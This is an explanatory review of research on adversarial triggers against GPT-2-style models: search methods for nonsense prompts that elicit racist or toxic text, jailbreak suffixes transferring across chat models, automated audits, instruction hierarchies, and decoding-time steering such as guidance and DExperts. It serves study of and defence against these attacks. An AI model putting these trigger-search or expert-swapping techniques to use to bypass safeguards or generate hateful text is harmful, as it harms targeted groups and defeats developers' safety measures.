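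Their tests on the parts of the trigger are easier to interpret. The paper doesn't name the model used for these tests, but it was probably OPT-350M, another GPT-style model on which the trigger worked unchanged. They tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words. Only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those kept the original last word in place. When they replaced the last word with each of 100 random English words in turn, only five led to problematic output.

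The fragments and the last word each have little effect without the other. Suppose a neutral prompt led to racist text 1% of the time. The last word alone raises that to 2%, and the fragments with an unrelated last word raise it to about 5%. If the two were independent, their effects on the log-odds would add, and the whole trigger would produce racist text about 10% of the time. Wallace and colleagues measured 63%. This suggests that most of the trigger's strength comes from the combination, though the calculation is crude because the 1% is invented and the other figures come from different models and raters.

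### Nonsense that works like a sentence

A nonsense string may also work like an ordinary prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled strings that have nearly the same effect on a model as a given English prompt. They measured the difference by the KL divergence between the model's responses to the two prompts. Because the original prompt is fixed, minimising this divergence means finding the string that makes the original prompt's responses most probable. They drew 100 responses for each prompt and searched with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that builds on the search by Wallace and colleagues. Their main tests used 100 prompts and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model.

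Two prompts can apparently have similar effects on a model even when no reader would consider them similar. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of broken words with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 responses, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. If these figures are in natural-log units, a typical response is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

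The comparison makes the garbled strings look slightly better than they are, because the best searches started from GPT-4's suggestion. The garbled star prompt still contains "of stars", and the garbled version of a gardening question still contains "aerate soil". Searches that started this way beat GPT-4's suggestion on 92% of prompts. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it on 54%, which is about even but still remarkable for strings that began as nonsense. These results show that a garbled string can stand in for an English prompt in Vicuna and several other models, but Melamed and colleagues didn't test whether the GPT-2 trigger stands in for any particular English sentence.

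Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied what individual tokens in such strings do. They collected 208 ten-token strings, each of which made Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, generate exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. They then deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so some of the nonsense tokens are there only because the search has to fill ten places.

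The last token could almost never be removed. It usually forms a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, and such pairs are about as common in Pythia's training data as pairs in ordinary text. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the strings never occur in that data. Some earlier tokens act as keywords and can be replaced by only a few others, often with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other earlier tokens act as filler and can be replaced by hundreds of unrelated ones.

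This partly conflicts with the findings of Melamed and colleagues, who replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word and found that this disrupted garbled prompts more than natural ones. They concluded that even the strange tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements at each position and found many that changed nothing. The marker is itself unusual input, so it may do damage that other replacements don't. Word order does matter, though. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token except the last, the overlap with the original continuation fell to 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match.

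Rakotonirina and colleagues got similar results when they ran the same tests on natural prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of a Wikipedia passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Models may therefore process nonsense prompts the same way as ordinary text, using a few informative tokens followed by one that leads naturally into the continuation. The GPT-2 trigger fits this description, since its last word is meaningful and its effect depends on word order. But it is only one trigger, and it produces many different continuations of the same kind, while the strings in their study each reproduce a single continuation.

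### Automated audits of GPT-2

The same kind of search can help a developer find faults before releasing a model. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, looked for pairs of a prompt x and an output o that show some unwanted behaviour. The output has to be what the model generates by greedy decoding, and a scoring function φ(x, o) says how well the pair matches the behaviour. For example, φ can be high when the prompt starts with a celebrity's name and contains no toxic words while the output is toxic. Greedy decoding has no usable gradient, so the search maximises

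φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ sets how much the output's probability counts.

Wallace and colleagues fixed their target texts in advance, while ARCA, the method of Jones and colleagues, can change the output as well as the prompt. This makes the gradient estimate incomplete, because the gradient at an output token reflects how the token affects later ones but not how likely it was to follow the earlier ones. For the final token, the gradient is zero. ARCA computes the missing probability exactly and averages the rest of the estimate over several random tokens.

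On the 762M GPT-2, ARCA found hundreds of prompts with no toxic words that led to toxic statements about celebrities, including false claims that a politician was a murderer or a sex offender. AutoPrompt, an older search that builds on the method of Wallace and colleagues, never found a prompt that met the toxicity conditions. ARCA also searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of the 100 US senators, and succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of these prompts exposed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas.

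A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe. When Jones and colleagues fixed a toxic output of three tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded, and they couldn't always tell whether any prompt would have worked. Even for outputs that at least one run had reached, ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 only 58% of the time. Each prompt was built for one completion and was the model's entire context. The audit shows that short prompts can make GPT-2 produce many bad completions, but it doesn't show whether those prompts would still work inside a longer text.

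### Transfer to other models

The trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for one GPT-2 model also worked on a larger one trained on the same data. Jones and colleagues tested transfer from GPT-2 to a version of GPT-3, using 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with toxic text. The GPT-3 model produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for 20%.

Garbled versions of harmless prompts also transfer between models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings found on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 75% of Gemini Pro's responses, 62% of GPT-4's and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Strings found on a large Pythia model worked well on smaller Pythia models, but transfer from small to large was weaker.

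Harmful triggers were much less effective on some chat models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find strings that made chat models comply with requests they normally refuse, and reported that these strings worked across models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully.

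The results depended on how developers had trained the models to be safe. Six of the 13 had gone through preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people or other raters prefer. On three of these, Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, triggers found on other models left the share unchanged on average. Even triggers found directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised it by only 4 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate examples of safe answers were much easier to attack, although they also refused many harmful requests without a trigger.

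Meade and colleagues don't rule out transferable triggers. They used one search method and ran each search for at most 24 hours. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages apply to that generation.

Llama2-7B-Chat appears in both studies, which helps narrow down why the harmful triggers failed. It gave top-rated answers to 64 of the 100 garbled but harmless prompts, so it can make use of nonsense found on another model. Preference training seems to have blocked the harmful answers without making the model ignore strange strings. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different strings and measures, and the harmless prompts often kept a few revealing words.

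Nonsense triggers also look odd, so a filter that rejects text with high perplexity can catch many of them. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make triggers more natural by allowing only common patterns of word types and penalising strings to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. They used GPT-2 only to score fluency and attacked a classifier of film reviews, so the results don't extend to text generation. One of their triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is readable English. Their best triggers cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, compared with 9% for the original search.

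Such a trigger works partly because it is an insult. Putting "bad bad bad" before the reviews lowered accuracy to 38%. Wallace and colleagues had banned sentiment words from their searches to avoid this kind of shortcut. Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained the classifier on reviews with triggers attached, but in a test with negative reviews, its accuracy under attack rose from 3% to only 49%.

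## What happens when a trigger meets other text

Wallace and colleagues counted only samples in which the trigger was the whole prompt, but on a web page or in a chat it would have other words around it. If context dominates, a short argument predicts the outcome:

1. A base model receives nothing but tokens.
2. Every token counts as evidence about what comes next.
3. A trigger is a string that a search selected for unusually strong evidence.
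4. So a trigger can set the theme, while the surrounding text still fixes the grammar, the subject and the exact words.

GPT-2 processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the order of the trigger and the user's words matters. A trigger that comes first can affect how the model processes the user's words. One that comes last can't, but it is right next to the continuation. Nearly all tests on GPT-2 put the trigger first.

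### Tokens that count for little

Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete or replace many tokens in machine-made prompts, so the claim that every token counts is too strong. After seeing the continuation, they also marked the tokens that looked important to them. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly recognise which tokens matter.

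Some parts of ordinary prompts also matter less than a reader would expect. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the correct labels in a prompt's worked examples with random ones hardly lowered the models' performance.

The GPT-2 trigger depends on more of its tokens. Subhash and colleagues deleted parts of it one at a time, starting from the left, and generated ten sentences with each shortened version. Racist output became rarer with each deletion. Ten sentences per version can show a trend but are too few to measure its size.

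Word order mattered for the trigger too, since only 6 of its 24 possible orders worked. Ordinary text seems to depend on order much less. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested the smallest GPT-2 on text in which the order of the preceding words was hidden. The model could largely infer the order, and it predicted the next word almost as well as when the order was visible. The trigger probably differs because its fragments have no usual order for the model to infer.

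### Where the strength comes from

Subhash and colleagues found no clear sign that triggers work by drawing attention away from the rest of the text. In a film review classifier, trigger tokens did not receive a disproportionate share of attention. In OPT-350M, the main pattern was that the trigger's last word attended strongly to itself. Attention weights are only part of the computation, so a trigger could still reduce the influence of the surrounding text in other ways.

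Hostile vocabulary doesn't explain the trigger's strength either. Subhash and colleagues replaced the trigger's last word with each word of the racist text used as the search target. Even the offensive words produced no consistent effect.

A trigger's topic also affects how strong it can be. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) searched for triggers on four topics, one of them PizzaGate, a debunked political conspiracy theory. For each topic they used three sets of target sentences: one supporting a claim, one opposing it and one mixing the two. They found 50 triggers per set and sampled 20 continuations per trigger from the smallest GPT-2, or 12,000 in all. The ranges below cover the three sets.

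| Topic | Continuations on topic, average trigger | Best trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Flat Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

The figures for the best triggers are probably too high, because the best of 50 triggers was picked and scored on the same 20 samples. The averages don't have this problem, and they differ widely between topics. GPT-2's training data probably contained far more about vaccines than about a flat Earth, so a flat-Earth trigger has to produce a topic that GPT-2 is much less likely to write about. Heidenreich and Williams suggest that narrow topics may have fewer strings that work. One of their failed flat-Earth triggers contained a fragment of "relativity", and GPT-2 wrote about gravity and Einstein.

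### Theme, subject and wording

It was easier to make GPT-2 write about a topic than to make it take a chosen side. Climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change, even when the target sentences denied it. Vaccine triggers tended to produce text opposing vaccination, regardless of the targets' position. Opposing targets could weaken these tendencies but did not reverse them on average. For PizzaGate and the flat Earth, changing the targets changed which side the text took, but so few continuations were on topic that Heidenreich and Williams warn against broad conclusions.

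The racist trigger separates theme from subject more clearly. Its last word evidently determines whom the text is about, while the fragments before it make the text hostile. When Subhash and colleagues replaced the last word with another group's name, the model produced hostile text about that group. The same happened with nationalities such as Americans and Russians, which never appeared in the target text.

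That last word is still part of the trigger, so the result doesn't show what a user's own words would do. Wallace and colleagues print two continuations from the smallest GPT-2 with user text after the trigger. In the one that follows "my mother", she calls the narrator a racist and the narrator agrees. The user's words set the subject of the sentence, but the theme comes from the trigger. The continuation after "yesterday" starts "I'm going to be", which is the wrong tense. So even these two hand-picked samples only partly support the idea that the user's text controls the grammar.

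Better evidence comes from Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*. Their prompts for the smallest GPT-2 consisted of a trigger, a mention of a person and an opening such as "was described as". They searched for triggers that would make GPT-2 write negatively about one group and positively about another, by maximising

F(negative, A) + F(positive, B) − F(positive, A) − F(negative, B)

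F(negative, A) is the total log-probability of a set of negative sample texts when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group A. The other terms are defined the same way. The search for a trigger therefore included the user's words from the start.

They then generated 1,000 continuations per condition and used a classifier to rate how each would affect people's opinion of the person described. Triggers could widen or reverse the existing gap between two groups. The same trigger pushed the text in opposite directions depending on whether "The man" or "The woman" came next. This is hard to explain as a simple sum of evidence, in which each token adds a fixed amount regardless of what follows it.

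The continuations still reflected the trigger's topic for both groups. When the string included "Ministers" and "UNESCO", they were full of words about international relations, including "terrorist" and "criminal" for one group and "diplomat" and "strong" for the other. Another string, made partly of fragments about cameras and nature conservation, led GPT-2 to generate that a person was known for "their love of nature", which properly completes the user's sentence but introduces a theme the user never mentioned.

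Text generated with triggers was also about as grammatical as text generated without them. On a scale where 5 means no errors, human raters gave average scores of 4.7 to 5.0 to text with triggers and 4.8 to 4.9 to text without them. Sheng and colleagues had banned punctuation and digits from their triggers after noticing that some punctuation led to worse text, so the scores apply only to triggers found under that restriction. The raters also had instructions to accept nonsense as long as it was grammatical, so the scores don't show that the text made sense.

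Sheng and colleagues also tested a trigger designed to make replies kinder, using DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for conversation. They put it before questions such as "What was Molly known for?", with names that are common among Black or White Americans. With negative replies scored as −1 and positive ones as +1, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for the Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for the White names. Names not used to find the trigger gave nearly the same results. The trigger didn't determine the wording of the replies. With one such trigger, which contained "MIT", the model answered the question for one name by describing a professor at MIT and for another by describing a job at a consulting firm.

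Wallace and colleagues expected this limit, so they aimed for a kind of content rather than one fixed output. The limit applies to triggers that have to work on many different inputs. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can control the output exactly, as the ten-token strings from Rakotonirina and colleagues show. The continuations they produced were 8.4 tokens long on average, and the researchers found that strings of fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough, so producing a specific short sentence took about as many tokens as the sentence itself.

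### Moving and shuffling triggers in question-answering models

Wallace and colleagues tested placement and order on BiDAF, not GPT-2. BiDAF is an older question-answering model that reads a passage in both directions and picks a span of it as the answer. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia passages. Each trigger contained a planted answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, with other words around it. An attack counted as successful only if the model picked exactly the planted answer.

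| Question | Number tested | Trigger at front of passage | Trigger at end | Surrounding words shuffled | Planted answer alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 37.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 34.4% | 13.5% | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| When | 713 | 39.4% | 13.9% | 21.2% | 28.6% |
| Where | 478 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 34.8% | 16.9% |

The search had optimised these triggers for the front of the passage. Moving them to the end helped only for "why" questions, and that gain of nine questions out of 155 could be chance. The losses for "who" and "when" questions are much too large to be chance. The shuffled figures are averages over ten random orders. The best of the ten came close to the original order for "when" and "where" questions, but for "why" questions the best order succeeded only 6.5% of the time.

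The model relied heavily on the words next to the planted answer, and removing them lowered the success rate for every type of question. When the researchers kept those words but planted a different answer, the attack still worked 41% to 49% of the time. Some of these words make sense, such as "because" in the "why" trigger, since it is the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions. But triggers the researchers built from strongly associated words did only slightly better than the planted answer alone, so these associations explain little of the effect.

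Another test comes close to measuring how a trigger competes with harmless text. Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions, whereas no trigger had reached 50% on this model with the full questions. The rest of the question had evidently prevented the triggers from working in more than half of cases, by helping the model find the relevant part of the passage.

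GPT-2 may behave differently. BiDAF can use text on both sides of a trigger and only has to select a span of existing text, whereas GPT-2 processes text from left to right and generates new text. The "why" result in particular isn't evidence that a trigger is stronger at the end of a GPT-2 prompt.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary how much harmless text stands before or after a token trigger in a GPT-2 style model. Sheng and colleagues always put a short phrase after the trigger, and Wallace and colleagues show too few samples with user text to draw conclusions from. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) comes closest, describing attacks on Pythia-70m, a small GPT-style model, with random text between the attack and the output. Up to about 100 tokens of separation made no visible difference, and beyond that the attack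 gradually weakened.

That attack changed the model's internal activations directly, which allows much finer adjustments than choosing tokens. Random text also does little to counteract a trigger, because it doesn't indicate any particular kind of document. A news report or a recipe might counteract one much sooner.

The missing experiment would cost little to run. It would compare four prompts: a harmless passage alone, the passage with the trigger before it, the passage with the trigger after it, and the passage with a random string in the trigger's place. The passages could range in length, such as 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 900 tokens, all of which fit in GPT-2's context window. They should include several kinds of text, since an angry forum post may strengthen a trigger's effect and a recipe may weaken it. Raters who can't see the prompts would label the continuations.

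The shape of the decline would help explain how triggers work. If a prompt is evidence about the type of document, hostile output should stay common as the first few harmless tokens are added, fall quickly once they offset the trigger, and settle near the rate for the passage without the trigger. If one neutral phrase after the trigger removed the effect, the trigger would probably depend on coming immediately before the continuation. This is a real possibility for GPT-2, because Wallace and colleagues ran their later searches without any user text between the trigger and the target.

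The experiment would need more than the 100 samples per prompt they used. If a long passage cut hostile output to 1% of samples, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 samples. With 1,000 samples, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

### What instruction training changes

In a base model, no text has more authority than any other. Developers of current chat systems try to change this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text. Messages from the developer should outrank a user's requests, and the model should follow instructions in a retrieved web page only if they don't conflict with instructions from higher-ranked sources. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from following instructions in general, because the hierarchy is about which instruction should prevail when two conflict.

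A 2024 proposal by Wallace and others used three levels. Wallace and colleagues created artificial conflicts between instructions and trained GPT-3.5 to resolve them, first with examples of correct behaviour and then with feedback on its answers, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Later work has added more levels. The 2026 paper uses five, so a model has to rank ten pairs of levels correctly.

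Models don't follow the ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models didn't consistently put the developer's instructions first and sometimes favored the user's request. The paper on five levels still reports a common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. A trained model appears to have learned to favor some sources, but other text can still outweigh that preference.

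One reason may be that the ranking often reaches the model as text, like everything else in the prompt. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), each instruction carries a privilege number written into the prompt, and an opening instruction explains which number takes priority. This allows any number of levels, even within a single message, but the numbers and the rule are themselves tokens. *IH-Benchmark* lists an alternative called instructional segment embeddings, which adds information about the source to each token's vector. Ordinary text can't imitate this signal, though the network still has to learn to act on it.

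IHEval, a 2025 evaluation, covers conflicts among developer messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool output. But as *IH-Benchmark* points out, IHEval supplies the tool calls and their results in advance, so it doesn't test a model that chooses and runs its own tools.

A nonsense trigger doesn't contain a recognisable instruction, but if it produced hostile text that the developer had forbidden, that would still count as a failure of the hierarchy in the framework that *IH-Benchmark* describes. Training on conflicts between readable instructions may not prevent such failures. The 2024 tests of chat models by Meade and colleagues didn't isolate any effect of a hierarchy.

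## Changing the weight of a prompt at the output

A developer who wants one part of a prompt to count for more can do little by editing the text, because a token is either in the prompt or it isn't. Writing "sad sad sad" to triple the word's weight creates a different text, which GPT-2 may well continue with a fourth "sad". Writing a whole instruction three times may not triple its effect either, since Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence from examples grows more slowly than their number. But a token's effect on the next-token logits is a list of numbers, which a program can multiply by 3, 0.4 or −1. This is the simplest form of continuous conditioning, an influence whose strength can be any real number.

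### The guidance formula

Call the part of the prompt to be weighted c, and everything else x, including the text generated so far. At each step the program runs the model twice, once with c and once without, and gives every candidate word w a score:

score(w) = log p(w | x) + g × [ log p(w | x, c) − log p(w | x) ]

The bracket is the effect of c on the word, and g is the steering strength. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

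The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The ratio p(w | x, c) / p(w | x) is proportional to p(c | x, w), the probability of c given the other text and the candidate word, so it is high for words that make c more probable. Raising this ratio to the power g, multiplying by p(w | x) and taking logarithms gives the score. At g = 0 the bracketed term is multiplied by zero, so c has no influence. At g = 1 the two log p(w | x) terms cancel, leaving log p(w | x, c), the ordinary model's score. Values above 1 exaggerate the influence of c, and negative values favor words that make c less probable.

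In an invented example, c is "The hotel was filthy." and x is "Breakfast was", with three possible next words.

| Strength g | "good" | "cold" | "vile" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| 0 (without c) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 (ordinary model) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 77% |

The complaint about the hotel makes "cold" more likely, but at g = 3 "cold" is less likely than without the complaint. The complaint multiplies the probability of "vile" by 3 and that of "cold" by only 1.33, and raising both factors to the third power widens the gap. High strengths therefore favour the words most typical of c over words that merely fit it.

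Large values of g can also promote very rare words. Suppose "verminous" has a probability of 0.0001% without c and 0.01% with it. The ratio is 100, its cube is a million, and at g = 3 the word would get 22% of the total. A language model's estimates for such rare words are unreliable, and a large g can amplify these errors as well as meaning.

### Guidance in the GPT-2 family

The method was first used in image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance because it replaced a separate classifier that checked the picture against its caption. Image models need special training to work without a caption, but a language model can simply process a shorter text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) compared g = 1.5 with the ordinary g = 1 on standard tests. The run without c kept only the last token of the prompt, so c was nearly the whole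 prompt.

| GPT-2 model | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | SciQ (science questions) | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 32.6% → 44.6% | 64.4% → 70.8% | 51.6% → 50.5% |
| Medium | 43.0% → 55.8% | 67.2% → 76.7% | 53.1% → 52.1% |
| Large | 47.7% → 60.5% | 69.4% → 78.8% | 55.4% → 54.4% |
| XL | 51.2% → 62.5% | 76.1% → 82.4% | 58.3% → 55.6% |

On LAMBADA, the medium model with guidance scored higher than the XL model without it. The last word of each LAMBADA passage is hard to guess from the final sentence alone, so extra weight on earlier text should help. With guidance, WinoGrande scores fell slightly at every model size, and Sanchez and colleagues don't know why.

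Guidance runs the model twice per token, so it is fairer to compare it with an unguided model twice the size. Across nine tests, Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference on five, while guidance did better on two and the larger model on the other two. They conclude that guidance generally works as well as doubling the model's size, although finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two perform equally.

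On 164 programming tasks, a 350-million-parameter code model solved 11.0% at the first attempt with g = 1. Mild guidance (g = 1.1) raised this to 11.8%, but stronger guidance (g = 2) lowered it to 8.6%. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% with g = 1 to 20.1% with g = 1.1 and 17.6% with g = 2, so even mild guidance made the attempts less varied. In a 7-billion-parameter model, guidance also concentrated probability on fewer tokens. Lowering the temperature does this too, but it keeps the candidate tokens in the same order, whereas guidance changed their order.

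An alternative prompt can also replace the text without c. For a chatbot, Sanchez and colleagues contrasted an instruction to write, for example, a sad response with the model's default instruction, so that g multiplied only the difference between them. At g = 3, human raters judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and its relevance to the user's question did not decline until g = 4. Sanchez and colleagues didn't test guidance on malicious prompts, but the formula would also amplify an adversarial trigger in c.

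### Favouring a document over memory

The same arithmetic can make a model rely on a supplied document when the document conflicts with the model's training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls this context-aware decoding. Its strength parameter α equals g − 1, and c is the document or instruction that should take priority. In one test, the instruction asks for a quote ending in "early" and the text to continue is "Better late than", but ordinary decoding produces "never".

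They tested GPT-Neo, an open model of the same general design as GPT-2, but not GPT-2 itself. With g = 2, the version with 2.7 billion parameters followed such instructions 47.3% of the time, up from 22.5%. In a second test, they replaced the correct answer in a document with a random name and counted how often the model gave the replacement. Doubling the document's weight raised this from 19.1% to 41.2%, so the model still failed to give the document's answer more than half the time.

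In another model family, OPT, the benefit on both tests grew with model size. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised. For FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the method slightly lowered accuracy on questions with unaltered documents, from 85.5% to 82.5% in the larger version. As its title suggests, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) attempts to use context this way without making outputs worse.

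### Steering away from a description

Asking a base model not to be offensive can backfire, as with the instruction not to mention elephants. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, instead asked GPT-2 XL for the unwanted text and used the answer as a warning. They put a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the prompt and compared the two next-token distributions:

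Δ(w) = p(w | prompt) − p(w | description, prompt)

If Δ is negative, the description makes the word more likely, and the program multiplies the word's probability by exp(λΔ), where λ is the strength. It changes the other words' probabilities only when it rescales all of them to sum to one.

Because Δ is a difference, not a ratio, the penalty depends on how probable a word already is. With λ = 10, a word that the description raises from 10% to 30% keeps 14% of its original weight. A word that rises from 0.1% to 1% keeps 91%, although its probability increased tenfold. This avoids large penalties for small changes in the probability of rare words, but it may miss unusual insults.

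Schick and colleagues tested the method on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to make many models produce highly toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 45.7% with λ = 10 and to 29.5% with λ = 100. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 with λ = 10 and to 21.4 with λ = 100. Human raters also found half as much toxicity with λ = 100 and rated the text slightly more fluent than before, so the higher perplexity didn't correspond to worse continuations. Banning 403 words worked about as well as λ = 10, but it also blocked harmless uses of those words.

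Self-debiasing judges each word before the model has generated the rest of the sentence. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (2023) found it less successful for biases that depend on more context, and concluded that it "performs a censorship function rather than debiasing". GPT-2 XL recognised these biases in finished text about as well as the original ones, so the difficulty seems to be acting on them one token at a time.

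### Contrasting models trained on an attribute

A description works only if the model understands it. GeDi and DExperts learn the attribute from labelled texts instead. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained the medium GPT-2 to generate text after a label such as "positive" or "negative". They then used it to guide GPT-2 XL. The small model computes how probable the text so far, plus each candidate word, would be under each label, and Bayes' rule converts the two results into the probability that the text has the wanted label:

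new p(w) ∝ p(w | x) × p(wanted label | x, w)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the guidance. An ordinary classifier would have to process all 50,257 candidates separately, while the small model needs only two runs. Generation therefore slowed only from 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone to 0.095. Comparing the two labels also removes what they have in common. Training on film reviews raises the probability of words like "cinematic" under both labels, so the effect cancels out and the guided text doesn't have to turn into a review.

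Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skip the conversion into a label probability. They trained one GPT-2 on wanted text, the expert, and another on unwanted text, the anti-expert. With logits z from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, the new logits are

z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

This has the same form as guidance, except that the bracketed term comes from two other models rather than from adding or removing part of the prompt. To guard against rare words, the program first discards every token outside the base model's top 90% of probability, and those tokens stay excluded at any strength.

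Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 XL measured the perplexity of the output.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large alone | 0.52 | 25.5 |
| Further training on the least toxic web text | 0.36 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 0.19 | 52.0 |
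| DExperts | 0.13 | 32.4 |

The self-debiasing figures don't belong in this table, because Schick and colleagues used harder prompts and measured perplexity on human text. Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 and equally fluent, but the difference in toxicity was modest. They picked DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they picked GPT-2. One reason is that toxic output was already rare. If all prompts carried the same risk, only about 3% of single continuations would be toxic, as with the smallest GPT-2, so most pairs of samples would contain no toxic text.

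DExperts can steer a model using only its output probabilities, without access to its internals. Liu and colleagues reduced the same measure for a small GPT-3 model from 0.52 to 0.11 using only the 100 highest token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. On GPT-2, DExperts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training to match GeDi. Anyone who swapped the expert and the anti-expert could produce hateful text with equally little data and training, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

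### A matrix on the output embeddings

LM-Steer, from Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, needs no second model during generation. It changes the unembedding step, h · e, where h is the final residual stream vector and e the word's output embedding, by adding a learned matrix W with an adjustable strength ε:

new logit = h · (e + εWe) = h · e + ε (h · We)

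Training chooses W so that a positive ε makes text with the wanted attribute more probable and a negative ε makes text without it more probable. For GPT-2 large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, equal to 0.2% of the model's parameter count. Each logit changes in proportion to ε, and two matrices can be added to control two attributes at once. When Han and colleagues demonstrated this with sentiment and toxicity, the two still affected each other, perhaps because negative text is more often toxic.

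On the test in the table above, they report a chance of 0.09 for LM-Steer on GPT-2 large. The perplexity of 28.3 may not be comparable, since they name GPT-2 large as the scorer, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. They also tested a simpler version that adds a fixed amount to each word's logit regardless of context. Its chance was 0.15, close to that of DExperts. Much of the toxicity that this test detects must therefore come from individual words, which a fixed penalty can suppress.

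Changing the strength, ε, can alter more than the attribute. In one example, GPT-2 large continues "What's" with a remark about car engines at ε = 0. At a moderate positive strength it writes "What's on your mind?" twice, and at a higher one it writes a passage about Netflix. At negative strengths it produces insults.

### When the prompt points the other way

All these methods reweight words that the model already considers possible in context. Liu and colleagues tested how far this reweighting can overcome a prompt. Before steering, GPT-2 large continued their neutral prompts positively about half the time, and their negative prompts produced 25 negative continuations out of 25. They then steered the model towards positive text.

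| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large alone | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

At the same strength, DExperts nearly always produced a positive continuation after a neutral prompt but failed almost two times in three after a negative one. LM-Steer had the same difficulty on GPT-2 large, where 90.7% of continuations were positive after neutral prompts and 41.2% after negative ones. DExperts' anti-expert alone had little effect after negative prompts, since making negative words less likely doesn't supply positive ones.

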